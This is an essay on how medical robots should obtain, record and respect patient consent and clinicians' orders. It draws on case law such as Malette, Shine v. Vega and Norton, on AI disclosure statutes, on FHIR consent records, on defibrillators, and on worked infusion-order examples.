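Most arguments about AI and consent concern software that advises doctors. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, its role is a material fact under *Canterbury v. Spence*, the leading US case on what a reasonable patient would want to know. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as important when hospitals substitute surgeons or let trainees take part, and Rodriguez sees AI as another such case. The proposed rule would require disclosure, but it would not let patients veto the use of AI or entitle them to human-only care.

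Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is more sceptical. It argues that existing US doctrine does not generally oblige doctors to mention AI, though the case for disclosure is stronger when the patient asks or when the software has an outsized role in the decision. Ashoo's *Disclosure Without Control* (2026) compares two surveys. In the AMA's, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, including 9% who were unsure which uses applied. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, only 16% said their providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46% did not know. A practical argument against requiring separate consent for each use is that patients would face many more of the forms they already fail to read. But the gap between the surveys also shows how little patients learn about the use of AI in their care when nobody is required to disclose it.

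The argument that hospitals use too many programs to tell patients about each one has little force for robots. A patient may encounter dozens of background programs during a hospital stay but perhaps only one machine with a needle, and telling them about that machine takes a sentence or two. The patient needs to be able to accept an antibiotic but refuse to have the machine give it in the same conversation, and a separate signature would add little to that.

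For the same reason, Rodriguez's rule cannot simply be applied to a robot that touches patients. Denying a veto may be acceptable for software that sorts scans, but a patient who refuses the robot has refused to be touched, and under *Malette* staff who go ahead anyway commit battery. The right to refuse does not by itself oblige the hospital to find a nurse instead. Chappell and Teven argue that a surgeon should honour the refusal even if the robot has better results, and should refer the patient elsewhere if the surgeon is no longer comfortable with the older method.

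Current US disclosure laws require much less. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a provider that uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment must disclose it by the date of first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be clear and in plain language, but the provider can give it through a hyperlink and has to tell the patient only that they are interacting with an AI system. A patient could receive the link at reception and never learn that a machine will hold the needle. Only the state attorney general, not the patient, can sue under the act, and only after giving the provider 60 days to correct the violation.

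Other statutes do not cover the robot. A second Texas law, S.B. 1188, covers AI used for diagnosis, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. The National Law Review reports that the law does not specify the content or form of the notice. Rhode Island's law, reprinted in full in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), applies to AI that documents visits. California requires AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and directions for reaching a human, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

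Illinois has a better standard for consent, though it covers AI in therapy rather than medical robots. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 statute that requires disclosure of the specific tool and its specific purpose, and under which a general intake form that mentions AI among unrelated material does not count as consent. The statute exempts physicians, so it applies to a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. A hospital could adopt the same standard for robots without waiting for legislation.

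A patient's consent will not always be enough. California's Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, restricts the use of AI rather than requiring its disclosure. The Medical Board of California (2026) describes it as barring health facilities from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people. A patient in Los Angeles might therefore agree to a robotic infusion that the clinic may not lawfully provide. The infusion's legality will depend largely on whether a robot supervised by a nurse acts "independently".

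### How hospitals store consent

Many electronic consent systems produce a PDF of a signed form. A nurse can read it, but a robot needs separate fields with fixed meanings.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards body HL7, is the main modern standard for exchanging health records. It divides records into "resources", each with a defined set of fields. The Consent resource includes a status, such as active or inactive, a patient, a date, a link to the source document, and a set of rules that permit or deny something. It can also record whether and when somebody confirmed an instruction with the patient or family, which is useful evidence that a signature alone doesn't provide.

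The specification for Release 4, the version on which US certification rules rely, states that HL7 has so far modelled the Consent resource only for privacy. It also lists treatment, research and advance care directives as intended uses. A rule in the resource specifies who may do what with which data, for what purpose and during what period, and the standard's suggested actions are to collect, access, use, disclose or correct information. The resource has no ready-made field for a dose, a site on the body or a limit on needle attempts.

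Software could mistake a patient's consent to data access for consent to treatment. FHIR allows the "actor" in a rule to be a device, so a hospital can properly store an active Consent that permits the infusion robot to access the patient's chart. Software that checked only for an active Consent naming this patient and this robot would find that record and allow the robot to put a needle in the patient's arm.

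Hospitals can add fields through FHIR's extension mechanism, but a robot from another supplier won't interpret them correctly unless the hospital and the supplier have agreed on their meaning. Until HL7 or somebody else publishes a common profile for treatment by a machine, each hospital will have to define its own.

### A consent record for a robotic infusion

Suppose a patient with pneumonia agrees on a Friday morning to three days of the antibiotic ceftriaxone through a drip. A record that a robot could use might look like this.

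| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Full name, date of birth, hospital number |
| Who decided | The patient (otherwise the surrogate, and the legal basis) |
| Capacity | Named nurse, Friday 09:10, no reason for doubt |
| Act | One cannula in either forearm; ceftriaxone 2 g by infusion, once a day |
| Operator | Robot or person (alternatives: person only; ask each time) |
| Limits | Two punctures by the robot, then a nurse takes over |
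| Information given | Named clinician, leaflet version, risks discussed, questions asked |
| How the patient agreed | Spoken, with the nurse as witness |
| Valid | Friday 09:15 to Monday 09:15 |
| Status | Active; last confirmed with the patient on Sunday at 08:50 |
| Recorded by | The nurse's digital signature |

A record of what a patient agreed to cannot prove that the same patient is in the bed. Suppose staff move this patient to another bay overnight and put somebody else in the bed. Every field in the record is still true, but the robot will treat the wrong person unless it compares the name and number with the wristband and, if the person is awake, asks for their name. Even these checks will fail if the new patient is wearing the previous patient's wristband and cannot speak.

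On Saturday the doctor replaces ceftriaxone with gentamicin, which can damage hearing and the kidneys. The order is valid, but the recorded consent doesn't cover the new drug, so the robot should stop and call a nurse. A broader entry, such as "intravenous antibiotics for this infection", would have let the infusion proceed. Doctors often rely on such broad consent, and it would be impractical for a robot to stop at every dose adjustment. For a violinist, though, the risk to hearing is plainly material in the *Montgomery* sense. A sensible entry might allow substitutions among drugs with similar risks and require a new conversation with the patient for anything else.

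Monday's dose runs late, and the robot arrives at 09:40, after the consent record has expired. The patient has not changed their mind. In English law, consent generally lasts until the patient withdraws it, although a material change in the facts calls for a fresh discussion, so the expiry time is a safeguard the hospital chose to add. The robot should still stop. A needless stop means only that a patient who is awake has to answer one question, whereas ignoring the expiry time would defeat the purpose of recording it.

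*A patient who agreed only to a human operator.* If the operator field reads "person only", the robot calls a nurse and does not try to change the patient's mind. Older records have no such field, and its absence should count as a refusal until someone asks the patient. Patients signed the older forms when only a person could have done the job, and *Perna* suggests that a court might not treat their consent as covering a substitution they did not expect.

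### A button, an arm or a "yes"

Much everyday consent involves no record. The classic case is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), from the highest court in Massachusetts. Mary O'Brien, a steerage passenger bound for Boston, stood in a line of women whom the ship's surgeon was vaccinating. She told him she had already been vaccinated. He replied that the vaccination had left no mark and that she must have another, and she held up her arm. She later sued and lost. The court reasoned that the surgeon could rely on her behaviour, "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been".

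O'Brien could see the surgeon, however, and knew what he was about to do. A patient who rests an arm in a machine may think it is only scanning for a vein, in which case resting the arm there is evidence of consent only to the scan. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, similarly warns that lying down on an examination couch does not show that a patient understands what the doctor proposes.

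A start button is better evidence if the patient presses it. The act is deliberate, it happens seconds before the needle goes in, and the machine can log the time. But the press doesn't show what the patient knew. With Aletta, the supervisor may press the button instead, which is no evidence that the patient agreed. A log that records only "start pressed" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The value of a spoken "yes" as evidence of consent depends on the question. Patients may say yes to "Are you ready?" out of politeness, or because they did not hear. Speech recognition software also makes mistakes, more often with some accents and with people who are short of breath. A robot gets better evidence by naming the act ("I am going to put a needle into your left arm to give you ceftriaxone. Do you agree?") and treating anything except a clear yes as a no.

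The amount of evidence needed should depend on what could go wrong. For a blood draw, it is enough that an informed adult presses the button after being told that a machine will do it, since the likely harms are a bruise or a faint. An infusion carries more risk, because a drug can cause a serious allergic reaction and can't be removed once it is in the body. In that case, the button press or "yes" serves as a final confirmation, in addition to a record of an earlier conversation. For surgery or any other irreversible procedure, a gesture to a machine should never be the main evidence of consent.

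### Pressure, and trust in a friendly machine

Even a clear, well-recorded yes may not be voluntary. O'Brien was under some pressure to agree, since passengers without a vaccination certificate faced quarantine in Boston. A robot adds another kind of pressure when its manner encourages unwarranted trust.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on "social" robots, which use faces, voices and gestures to prompt human responses. One robot persuaded people to help it for nearly 30% longer by adapting its script to their cultural background. Another got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot through a building. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 kept following it, away from the door they had come in by, although half had seen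 it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Berzuk and colleagues conclude that these reactions may be partly instinctive, so telling people that the warmth is artificial might not stop it from affecting them. If so, better disclosure cannot fix the problem, and the robot's design has to change. None of these experiments involved a patient deciding about a needle, and some patients may find it easier to refuse a machine than a nurse whose feelings they might hurt. But a hospital loses little by giving a bedside robot a plain voice and not letting it coax a patient who hesitates.

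Long waits may also pressure patients into accepting the robot. Policy Circle points out that the option of a human means little if hospitals make it so inconvenient that patients end up with the machine anyway. Managers can measure this by comparing waiting times. If the robot is free in five minutes and the phlebotomist in an hour and a half, a patient who has to get back to work will press the button to accept the robot, and the log entry will look the same as one for a free choice.

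## What may a robot do when the patient cannot consent or withdraws consent?

A robot that acted only on explicit consent could not treat an unconscious patient, a baby, or a man too feverish to follow a question. Doctors treat such patients every day, and the law allows this on grounds other than consent. Each ground needs its own evidence, which someone has to judge.

### Emergencies

In *Malette* the Ontario Court of Appeal took the usual conditions for emergency treatment from an American textbook. The patient must be unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, with nobody available who has authority to decide for them. Delay must carry a risk of death or serious injury. The treatment must be one that a reasonable person would agree to, and that this patient probably would too. The court thought it more accurate to say that necessity excuses the doctor than to call this implied consent,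 as some lawyers do. That seems right, since an unconscious patient has done nothing to imply consent.

The exception has firm limits. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Shine v. Vega* (1999) concerned Catherine Shine, who went to a Boston emergency department with a severe asthma attack on the understanding that she would receive only oxygen. The doctor, Jose Vega, decided she needed a breathing tube. She tried to leave, and staff brought her back and strapped her down. About 45 minutes later they put the tube in. Nobody asked for consent from her sister, who was in the building, or from her father, who had spoken to a hospital doctor by telephone. A blood test had meanwhile shown some improvement, but Vega had not read the result.

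The higher court held that a competent patient can refuse treatment even in a life-threatening emergency. It ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that patients have no such right. The court also held that if the patient is not competent, staff should seek a relative's consent when time allows. The doctor has to prove that the emergency exception to consent applied.

A robot could gather some of this proof by logging blood pressure, failures to respond and the times staff rang the family. It can't reliably tell a patient who is unable to answer from one who is refusing to, so a clinician has to make that judgment and sign it. The permission to treat without consent also lapses when the patient wakes up, so the robot would have to ask again before giving a second dose.

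### Surrogates, earlier refusals and children

When there is time, a surrogate's agreement can replace the patient's. At least 46 US states have laws that let next of kin decide, according to the Wisconsin Hospital Association (WHA, 2026). The Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025) ranks the people who may act when the patient has no available agent or guardian. In Delaware, a clinician may require a declaration, under penalty of perjury, of the facts that give a surrogate authority (*Del. Code tit. 16 § 2512*). In England, relatives have no automatic power to decide. Unless the patient has appointed an attorney or a court has appointed a deputy, staff decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family. Staff could therefore rely on a record that says only "daughter agreed" to give an infusion in Utah, but not in England.

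Software that checks a surrogate's name against a document can't determine whether the surrogate is deciding for the patient's sake. In Opinion 2.1.2 of its ethics code, the AMA (2022) tells physicians to consult an ethics committee or similar body if a surrogate's decision mainly serves someone else's interests or is clearly not what the patient would have chosen.

An earlier refusal by the patient takes priority over both the surrogate's consent and the emergency exception. Shulman doubted Malette's card because she might have changed her religion, signed under family pressure, or never understood the risk. The court accepted that his doubts were honest but found no evidence to support them. The same card would probably be invalid in England, where the Mental Capacity Act requires a witness's signature on an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment.

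Software may find refusals better than people do, since it can search every record in seconds. Some will be orders. Opinion 5.2, also from the AMA (2022), tells physicians to record orders to forgo specific treatments, such as antibiotics. If the robot finds a refusal, it should wait and call a doctor, who can judge whether the refusal is valid and covers this treatment. A person still has to look for refusals that aren't in the database, such as a card in the patient's purse.

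English law lets children consent to treatment at 16, or earlier if they understand enough. Otherwise a parent usually decides. When a parent decides, the evidence is the parent's recorded permission, proof that this adult has parental responsibility, and a clinician's note on what the child understands. With a parent's agreement, a nurse may hold a frightened four-year-old's arm still for a needle, but a robot shouldn't, because it can't judge when the holding has become harmful.

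### Treatment ordered by law

The law sometimes permits treatment over the objection of a patient who understands it. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows this for many detained patients, but only to treat their mental disorder. In 1993 a man with schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, refused the amputation of a gangrenous foot. The High Court found that he had capacity and upheld his refusal. A detention order in the file would therefore not authorise the antibiotic infusion.

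The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that the state may override a person's choice in order to remove a health threat to the community. But such powers don't always include compulsory treatment. English magistrates, for example, can order the isolation of someone with a dangerous infection but can't order that person to take medicine.

For compulsory treatment, the evidence of authority is the legal order, including which treatment it covers and when it expires. The clinician responsible under that order has to confirm it applies and should be in the room. Compulsory treatment may involve force, and staff have to decide from minute to minute whether force is still justified.

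### Should a robot ever presume consent?

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) uses American tort law to sort these situations. Actual consent is a person's real willingness, whether expressed in words or inferred from their conduct. Apparent consent occurs when a person is not willing but someone reasonably believes they are. O'Brien's raised arm on the steamship might be an example.

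Presumed consent is different because the actor knows that the person has not agreed but acts on the belief that they would if asked, as when someone pushes a child out of the path of a car. Constructive consent goes further and permits certain minor acts despite an objection, on the ground that a reasonable person would consent. For example, a police officer may make a driver wait at the scene of an accident.

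A medical robot should not rely on constructive consent, because putting a needle in a patient's arm is not a minor act and patients have the right to refuse even for unreasonable reasons. Whenever a robot accepts a "yes", it relies on apparent consent, and the way to remedy errors in apparent consent is to ask the patient a better question.

Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether a robot should ever presume consent, and ask whether designers should restrict any such power to a few specific behaviours. Designers should restrict it, because a robot that could infer "this patient would agree if asked" could do so for almost any beneficial treatment, and would be most likely to do so when asking was inconvenient. A hospital can instead decide in advance to presume consent for one named act in defined circumstances and leave the robot only to detect those circumstances, which is roughly how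 defibrillators already work.

### Machines that shock people who cannot agree

Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) are kept in public places such as railway stations. A bystander sticks the pads on someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code defines an AED partly by its ability to determine "without intervention by the user" whether to shock. With most models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, but fully automatic models deliver it themselves.

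Hardly anyone objects to an AED shocking a patient who can't consent, for reasons fairly specific to this case. Ventricular fibrillation, the main rhythm that AEDs treat, stops the heart from pumping and causes unconsciousness within seconds, so finding that a patient needs the shock also shows that they can't answer. Congress found that each minute's delay in restoring a normal rhythm cuts the chance of survival by 10%. The shock is also the only treatment to choose, and nearly everyone would want it.

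The devices also rarely shock the wrong rhythm. Even though they are used on people who are about to die, they more often miss a rhythm that needs a shock than shock one that does not. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* covers 285 cardiac arrests outside hospital. During resuscitation, the software recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock and correctly withheld a shock for at least 99.3% of each type of rhythm that did not. In a study of children, *Automated external defibrillator*, the software missed nine of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly flagged three of 1,515 others.

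An AED cannot detect that a patient has refused resuscitation, though a bystander might find a do-not-resuscitate bracelet. The federal law that protects AED users from liability excludes hospitals and health professionals doing their jobs, so it would not cover a robot on a hospital ward.

Some patients at risk of cardiac arrest wear a defibrillator in a vest, which warns them before it delivers a shock. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* describes a vibration, a siren and a spoken warning to bystanders, with a typical response time of 25 seconds for fibrillation and 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that some people tolerate. A conscious patient can hold off the shock by pressing a response button. If the patient passes out, the device delivers the shock (*Sudden cardiac death while waiting*).

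The button on a defibrillator vest tests whether the patient is conscious and lets the patient refuse a shock. Veltmann, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, followed 781 German patients. The vest correctly shocked ten of them, for 13 episodes. Another 22 patients used the buttons to prevent shocks in 47 episodes. In 24 of those episodes, the vest had correctly detected sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patients were awake and did not need the shock.

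With an implanted defibrillator, the patient agrees at the time of surgery to shocks that may come years later. That agreement is real, but it can become outdated. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,606 patients who had died with such devices. Staff had switched off the shock function before death in 42%, and a third of those deactivations came on the last day of life. Some of the other patients died suddenly or may have wanted the protection to the end. Still, a dying patient can receive painful shocks because nobody discussed the decision again after ten years. A robot's long-standing permission to act would need a review date.

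Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, propose a phone app that would let conscious patients hold off shocks from implanted devices too. Above a programmed heart rate, the device could deliver a shock even while the patient was trying to stop it. That shock would rely on constructive consent unless the patient had agreed to the override beforehand.

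The case for defibrillators extends to other robots only where the same reasons hold. Adrenaline for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, comes close because it is a single standard injection into the thigh, the risk is low and minutes matter. A hospital could reasonably let a robot give it to a patient who had stopped responding, after a check for recorded refusals. The antibiotic infusion does not qualify, because many people who need antibiotics can talk, the choice of drug takes judgment, and there is usually time to fetch a doctor. If the patient is unconscious, the robot can place the cannula once the doctor has decided that the emergency exception applies and that consent can be presumed.

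### When the patient says stop

A patient can withdraw consent partway through a procedure. *Shirley Coulter and Thomas Coulter v. J. Kent Thomas, M.D.* (2000) concerned an automatic blood pressure cuff that inflated on Shirley Coulter's arm during eyelid surgery in Kentucky. By her account, she said "Take it off. I can't stand it", and the cuff inflated twice more before anyone removed it. Staff remembered her complaining only of tightness until the second inflation. The state's supreme court held that a jury should decide whether she had withdrawn consent, in which case continuing to use the cuff would be battery.

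Under the court's two-part test, the patient's words or acts must leave no reasonable doubt that the patient is withdrawing consent, and stopping must be medically feasible without harming the patient. In *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020), the Massachusetts Appeals Court adopted essentially the same rule in the case of a cancer patient whose family said they had heard her begging X-ray staff to stop. Complaints of pain are not enough to withdraw consent under this rule.

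When a robot stops, it must halt its current action at once and leave the patient in a safe state, meaning one in which nothing more has to be done immediately to prevent serious harm. How much more is needed to reach that state after the robot halts depends on when it stops.

If the patient withdraws consent before the needle enters, the robot should move the needle away and call a nurse. The patient is already safe, and there is no medical reason to finish. A robot that replied "this will only take a second" would be pressuring the patient.

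If the patient withdraws consent during a ceftriaxone infusion, the robot should stop the pump immediately, because a pause does little harm. It should leave the cannula in until a nurse has asked what is wrong. If the patient said stop because their throat was tightening, staff may need the cannula to treat an allergic reaction. Some drugs are more dangerous to interrupt. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion of noradrenaline could collapse within minutes if it stopped, so the robot would have to call for help and keep the drug running until a clinician took over.

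Suppose a patient under local anaesthetic withdraws consent halfway through an incision. The robot should stop cutting, but it should not automatically pull out its instrument, which may be holding a bleeding vessel closed. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al.* (1993) requires doctors to stop unless stopping would "seriously endanger the patient". That allows the robot to control the bleeding, and a surgeon to close the wound if leaving it open would be dangerous. Neither may finish the operation merely because it is nearly done. Engineers and surgeons should therefore work out before the operation how the robot can stop safely at each step. The robot should not start a step that it cannot safely stop unless a surgeon is ready to take over.

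Restarting a procedure after a patient withdraws consent requires new consent. In the Canadian case, a patient asked staff to stop an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and later agreed to continue. She was left quadriplegic. Her estate lost because her second consent was informed, and the court held that doctors must explain any material change in the risks before they resume. A robot that resumed on a timer would skip that conversation. So would a robot like Aletta, which halts when the arm moves, if it resumed just because the arm was still again, since stillness is not evidence of consent.

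### Unclear words, sedation and delirium

Patients don't always say "stop". Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that deny consent from cues that withhold it for now, such as "not yet", and cues that attach a condition. A robot should pause for all of them, and for "ow", "hang on" or an arm pulled away. The legal test is stricter, but because it decides when a patient can win damages, it is a poor guide to when a machine should pause. Two of the Kentucky judges thought that even "Take it off. I can't stand it" was not a clear withdrawal. If judges disagree about those words, a robot should not rely on speech recognition software alone to interpret them. A stop button in the patient's free hand would help.

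Sedation makes the legal position harder. 39 Essex Chambers' *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* describes an English case where a woman said she had withdrawn consent during an angiogram. The judge found that sedatives and painkillers had left her without the capacity to withdraw it, and that stopping after a life-threatening complication would have killed her. A rule that software ignores patients who have had a sedative would still be dangerous. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent*, advice from a doctors' indemnity organisation, says that staff should also stop, as soon as it is safe, when a patient without capacity wants to stop because of pain or discomfort. The robot should respond to "stop" in the same way whatever drugs the patient has been given, and leave the question of capacity to a clinician.

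Delirium, a sudden confusion common in sick older people, comes and goes. A woman may agree to her infusion at noon and pull at the tubing that night because she believes it is poison. Neither her earlier consent nor a surgical plan that her surrogate has approved authorises a robot to hold her down. The robot should pause while a nurse tries to calm her and a clinician reassesses her capacity and how urgently she needs the drug.

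### The cost of each mistake

A robot that pauses for every groan will often be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the patient really wants to stop, *S* the cost of a needless pause, and *C* the cost of continuing against the patient's will. Pausing is the better choice when *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, that is, when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *C*).

If continuing after a patient has withdrawn consent is 20 times as bad as pausing when they haven't, the robot should pause whenever the chance that they have withdrawn it exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a pause means a second puncture in someone with poor veins, the ratio might be only four to one, which raises the threshold to 20%. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers the robot should pause for needles and most infusions. The formula assumes that pausing does no harm to a patient who did want to stop, so it can't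 be used halfway through an incision.

A needless pause is also easy to correct, because the nurse can ask and the robot can carry on, but continuing by mistake can't be undone and its effects may outlast the procedure. Catherine Shine left hospital the next day, but her family said she had nightmares and swore never to go back. Two years later she had another severe attack and did not want to go to hospital. By the time her brother called an ambulance she was unconscious, and she died after two days of treatment.

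## How does a clinician's order authorise a robot to act?

A patient who agrees to an antibiotic allows someone to give it, but a clinician chooses the drug, dose and rate in an order. On an ordinary ward, several people handle the order before the drug reaches the patient, and any of them may notice a mistake. A robot that takes the nurse's place is the last to handle the order, so nobody after it can catch a mistake the others missed.

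### From the prescriber's screen to the patient's arm

Suppose a doctor decides to give the patient with pneumonia ceftriaxone. The doctor opens the chart, picks the drug and dose from a menu, and signs the order. Software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. Unless the dose is urgent, a pharmacist usually reviews the order before the pharmacy or a locked ward cabinet releases the drug. At the bedside, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, starts the infusion, records it, and watches for a reaction.

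Electronic ordering gets rid of bad handwriting and missing fields, but the gain in safety can be slow to arrive. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, followed an Australian children's hospital as it gave up paper. In the first 70 days prescribing errors did not fall, and the rate of potentially harmful ones rose by 62%. A year after the switch, errors overall were 36% below the level on paper, though the potentially harmful ones had only returned to about where they started. (The one-year figures come from a later sample, outside the randomised part of the study.)

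Some of these errors come from the ordering system. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) attributed about a third of the potentially harmful errors to the system's design or use, as when a prescriber picks the wrong line in a menu or opens the wrong patient's record. Four years after the switch, the rate of such errors was not significantly lower than at the start.

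Software that checks medication orders catches only what the hospital has set it up to catch. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial product scored 94% on a standard set of unsafe test orders with every alert switched on. Hospitals that used the same product in 2018 scored 65.7% on average, and the worst scored 24%. Two of the researchers work for the product's maker, which has an interest in blaming the settings rather than the product. But hospitals do have a reason to switch alerts off. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

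Staff who handle a prescription after it is written seem to catch only a minority of prescribing errors. In the Australian hospital, Westbrook and colleagues found evidence that somebody had noticed the error in 9% of cases when prescriptions were on paper and 17% a year after the switch. The true figures are probably higher, because nurses who ring the doctor about an error don't always record it.

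Doctors also correct their own orders, often within minutes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined 21.4 million orders from one year in a large US health system. Clinicians withdrew about 386,000 of them within half an hour. In some 11,500 cases the same clinician then entered the order for a different patient, and in about 20,000 cases the new order gave a different dose of a drug. The time a nurse takes to fetch a drug gives the doctor a chance to notice a mistake. A robot with a stocked drawer could have the infusion running in a couple of minutes. For drugs that are not urgent, a hospital should make the robot wait before it runs its final authorisation check.

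Barcodes help most at the bedside. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) observed 14,041 doses on hospital units with and without scanning. Errors other than mistimed doses fell from 11.5% of doses without scanning to 6.8% with it, and potentially harmful ones fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying out orders, which had affected 6.1% of orders, disappeared. The study compared units before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, note that results vary widely between studies, most of which come from the United States, where drugs usually reach the ward in single-dose packs.

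Nurses often don't use the barcode scanner as intended. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of four Dutch hospitals in which nurses worked around the barcode procedure for 62.7% of 5,793 doses. In *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, nurses sometimes confirmed a patient's identity from memory or from a bed number. A robot would not skip a scan because the ward is busy, which is probably the clearest gain from automating the step.

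A scan confirms only the label, though, and somebody may have filled the bag incorrectly. Ceftriaxone comes as a powder that nurses in many hospitals mix on the ward. Eze and colleagues also include a South African study of antibiotic infusions in intensive care, where 21.5% of the bags inspected had no drug label and only 8.3% carried the essential details. A robot should refuse a bag that has no label or lacks any of those details.

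A smart pump makes a final check by comparing its settings with a stored library of limits on each drug's concentration, dose and duration, and it alerts the user to any setting outside them, as *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains. Some hospitals now send the order straight to the pump. A manager interviewed for *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* said that the nurse only has to accept the drug, concentration and rate already on the screen. That is close to a robot following an order. Eze and colleagues review a study of three US hospitals in which errors with continuous infusions fell from 12.6 to 6.0 per 100 infusions after the hospitals introduced such a link. The evidence is thin, however. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*,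 found five studies of these links, which all reported benefits but were at serious risk of bias.

### The duty to question an order

A nurse is not obliged to carry out a signed order that looks unsafe. In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Co.* (1962), a Louisiana doctor ordered 3 cc of the heart drug digoxin for a three-month-old girl but did not say how to give it. He meant the oral syrup. The nurse, who did not know the syrup existed, thought the dose looked large and asked two other doctors, who raised no objection. She gave the drug by injection, in a form about five times as strong as the syrup, and the baby died. The court found the prescribing doctor negligent, and also the nurse, because she had not phoned him.

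Current US guidance for hospital inspectors, *A-0405* (2020), encourages hospitals to build a culture in which staff raise such concerns with the prescriber, and it calls for prompt answers.

Software would have stopped the order in *Norton* because a required field was empty, and it could also have checked the dose against the limits for an infant. It is harder to catch an order that is complete and within limits but wrong for the patient. Suppose the woman with pneumonia tells the robot that penicillin once made her throat swell, and her chart doesn't mention it. Ceftriaxone is related to penicillin. It may still be safe for her, but a nurse would stop and ask. The nearest equivalent for a robot is a rule that any new information bearing on the order pauses the infusion until a clinician has dealt with it.

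The robot's question must reach the prescriber or another doctor responsible for the patient, and must state the concern. Letting whoever is nearest tap "override" would offer about as little protection as the reassurance in *Norton*. If nobody replies, the robot should call the nurse in charge and keep waiting. It also can't ask about everything, or clinicians will dismiss its questions without reading them, as they already do with some alerts.

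### What an order has to contain

Under *A-0405*, every drug order must give the patient's name, the date and time, the drug, the dose, frequency and route, and the prescriber's name. Where they apply, it must also give age and weight, the concentration, the quantity or duration, and any special instructions. Nurses rely on their training for what the order leaves out. For example, "ceftriaxone 2 g intravenously once a day" does not mention a cannula or what to do if the arm swells.

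For a robot, the hospital has to write these things down, including the procedure itself, either in the order or in an attached protocol. An order for an intravenous drug arguably implies permission to place a cannula, but the hospital should say whether it still does when a robot places it.

"Once a day" is vague too. The federal guidance allows a dose to be given up to half an hour before or after the scheduled time if the hospital classes the drug as time-critical, and up to two hours before or after for other daily drugs. It lists antibiotics as drugs that a hospital may class as time-critical. A robot that gives a once-daily antibiotic 40 minutes after the scheduled time could therefore be on time in one hospital and late in another.

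An order for a robot also needs an end date and conditions for stopping early, because the robot would otherwise keep hanging drip bags after the patient had recovered. A nurse would probably notice the recovery and ask whether the drip should continue.

### A noradrenaline infusion

Noradrenaline tightens the blood vessels and raises blood pressure. Staff may adjust it every few minutes in a patient in shock, so the prescriber authorises a range, here 0.05 to 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute. The pump needs a rate in mL per hour:

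rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration.

For an 80 kg patient and a solution of 16 micrograms per mL, the lowest dose is 0.05 × 80 × 60 / 16 = 15 mL per hour and the highest is 0.3 × 80 × 60 / 16 = 90 mL per hour.

The Joint Commission's *Medication Administration* requires orders of this kind to state the drug, the route, the starting rate, the size and frequency of rate changes, the maximum rate and a measurable target, though the target may be in a separate order. An order for a robot must state more than this. The limits below are invented for illustration and are not clinical advice.

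| Part of the order | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Name, hospital number, 80 kg on the bed scale this morning |
| Drug and route | Noradrenaline 16 micrograms per mL, through a central vein |
| Start | 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute (15 mL per hour) |
| Changes | Up or down by 0.02 (6 mL per hour), at most every 5 minutes |
| Range | 0.05 to 0.3 (15 to 90 mL per hour) |
| Target | Mean arterial pressure of 65 to 75 mmHg |
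| Call a clinician | At either end of the range with the target unmet; if the dose doubles within 30 minutes; if the pressure signal is lost or doubtful |
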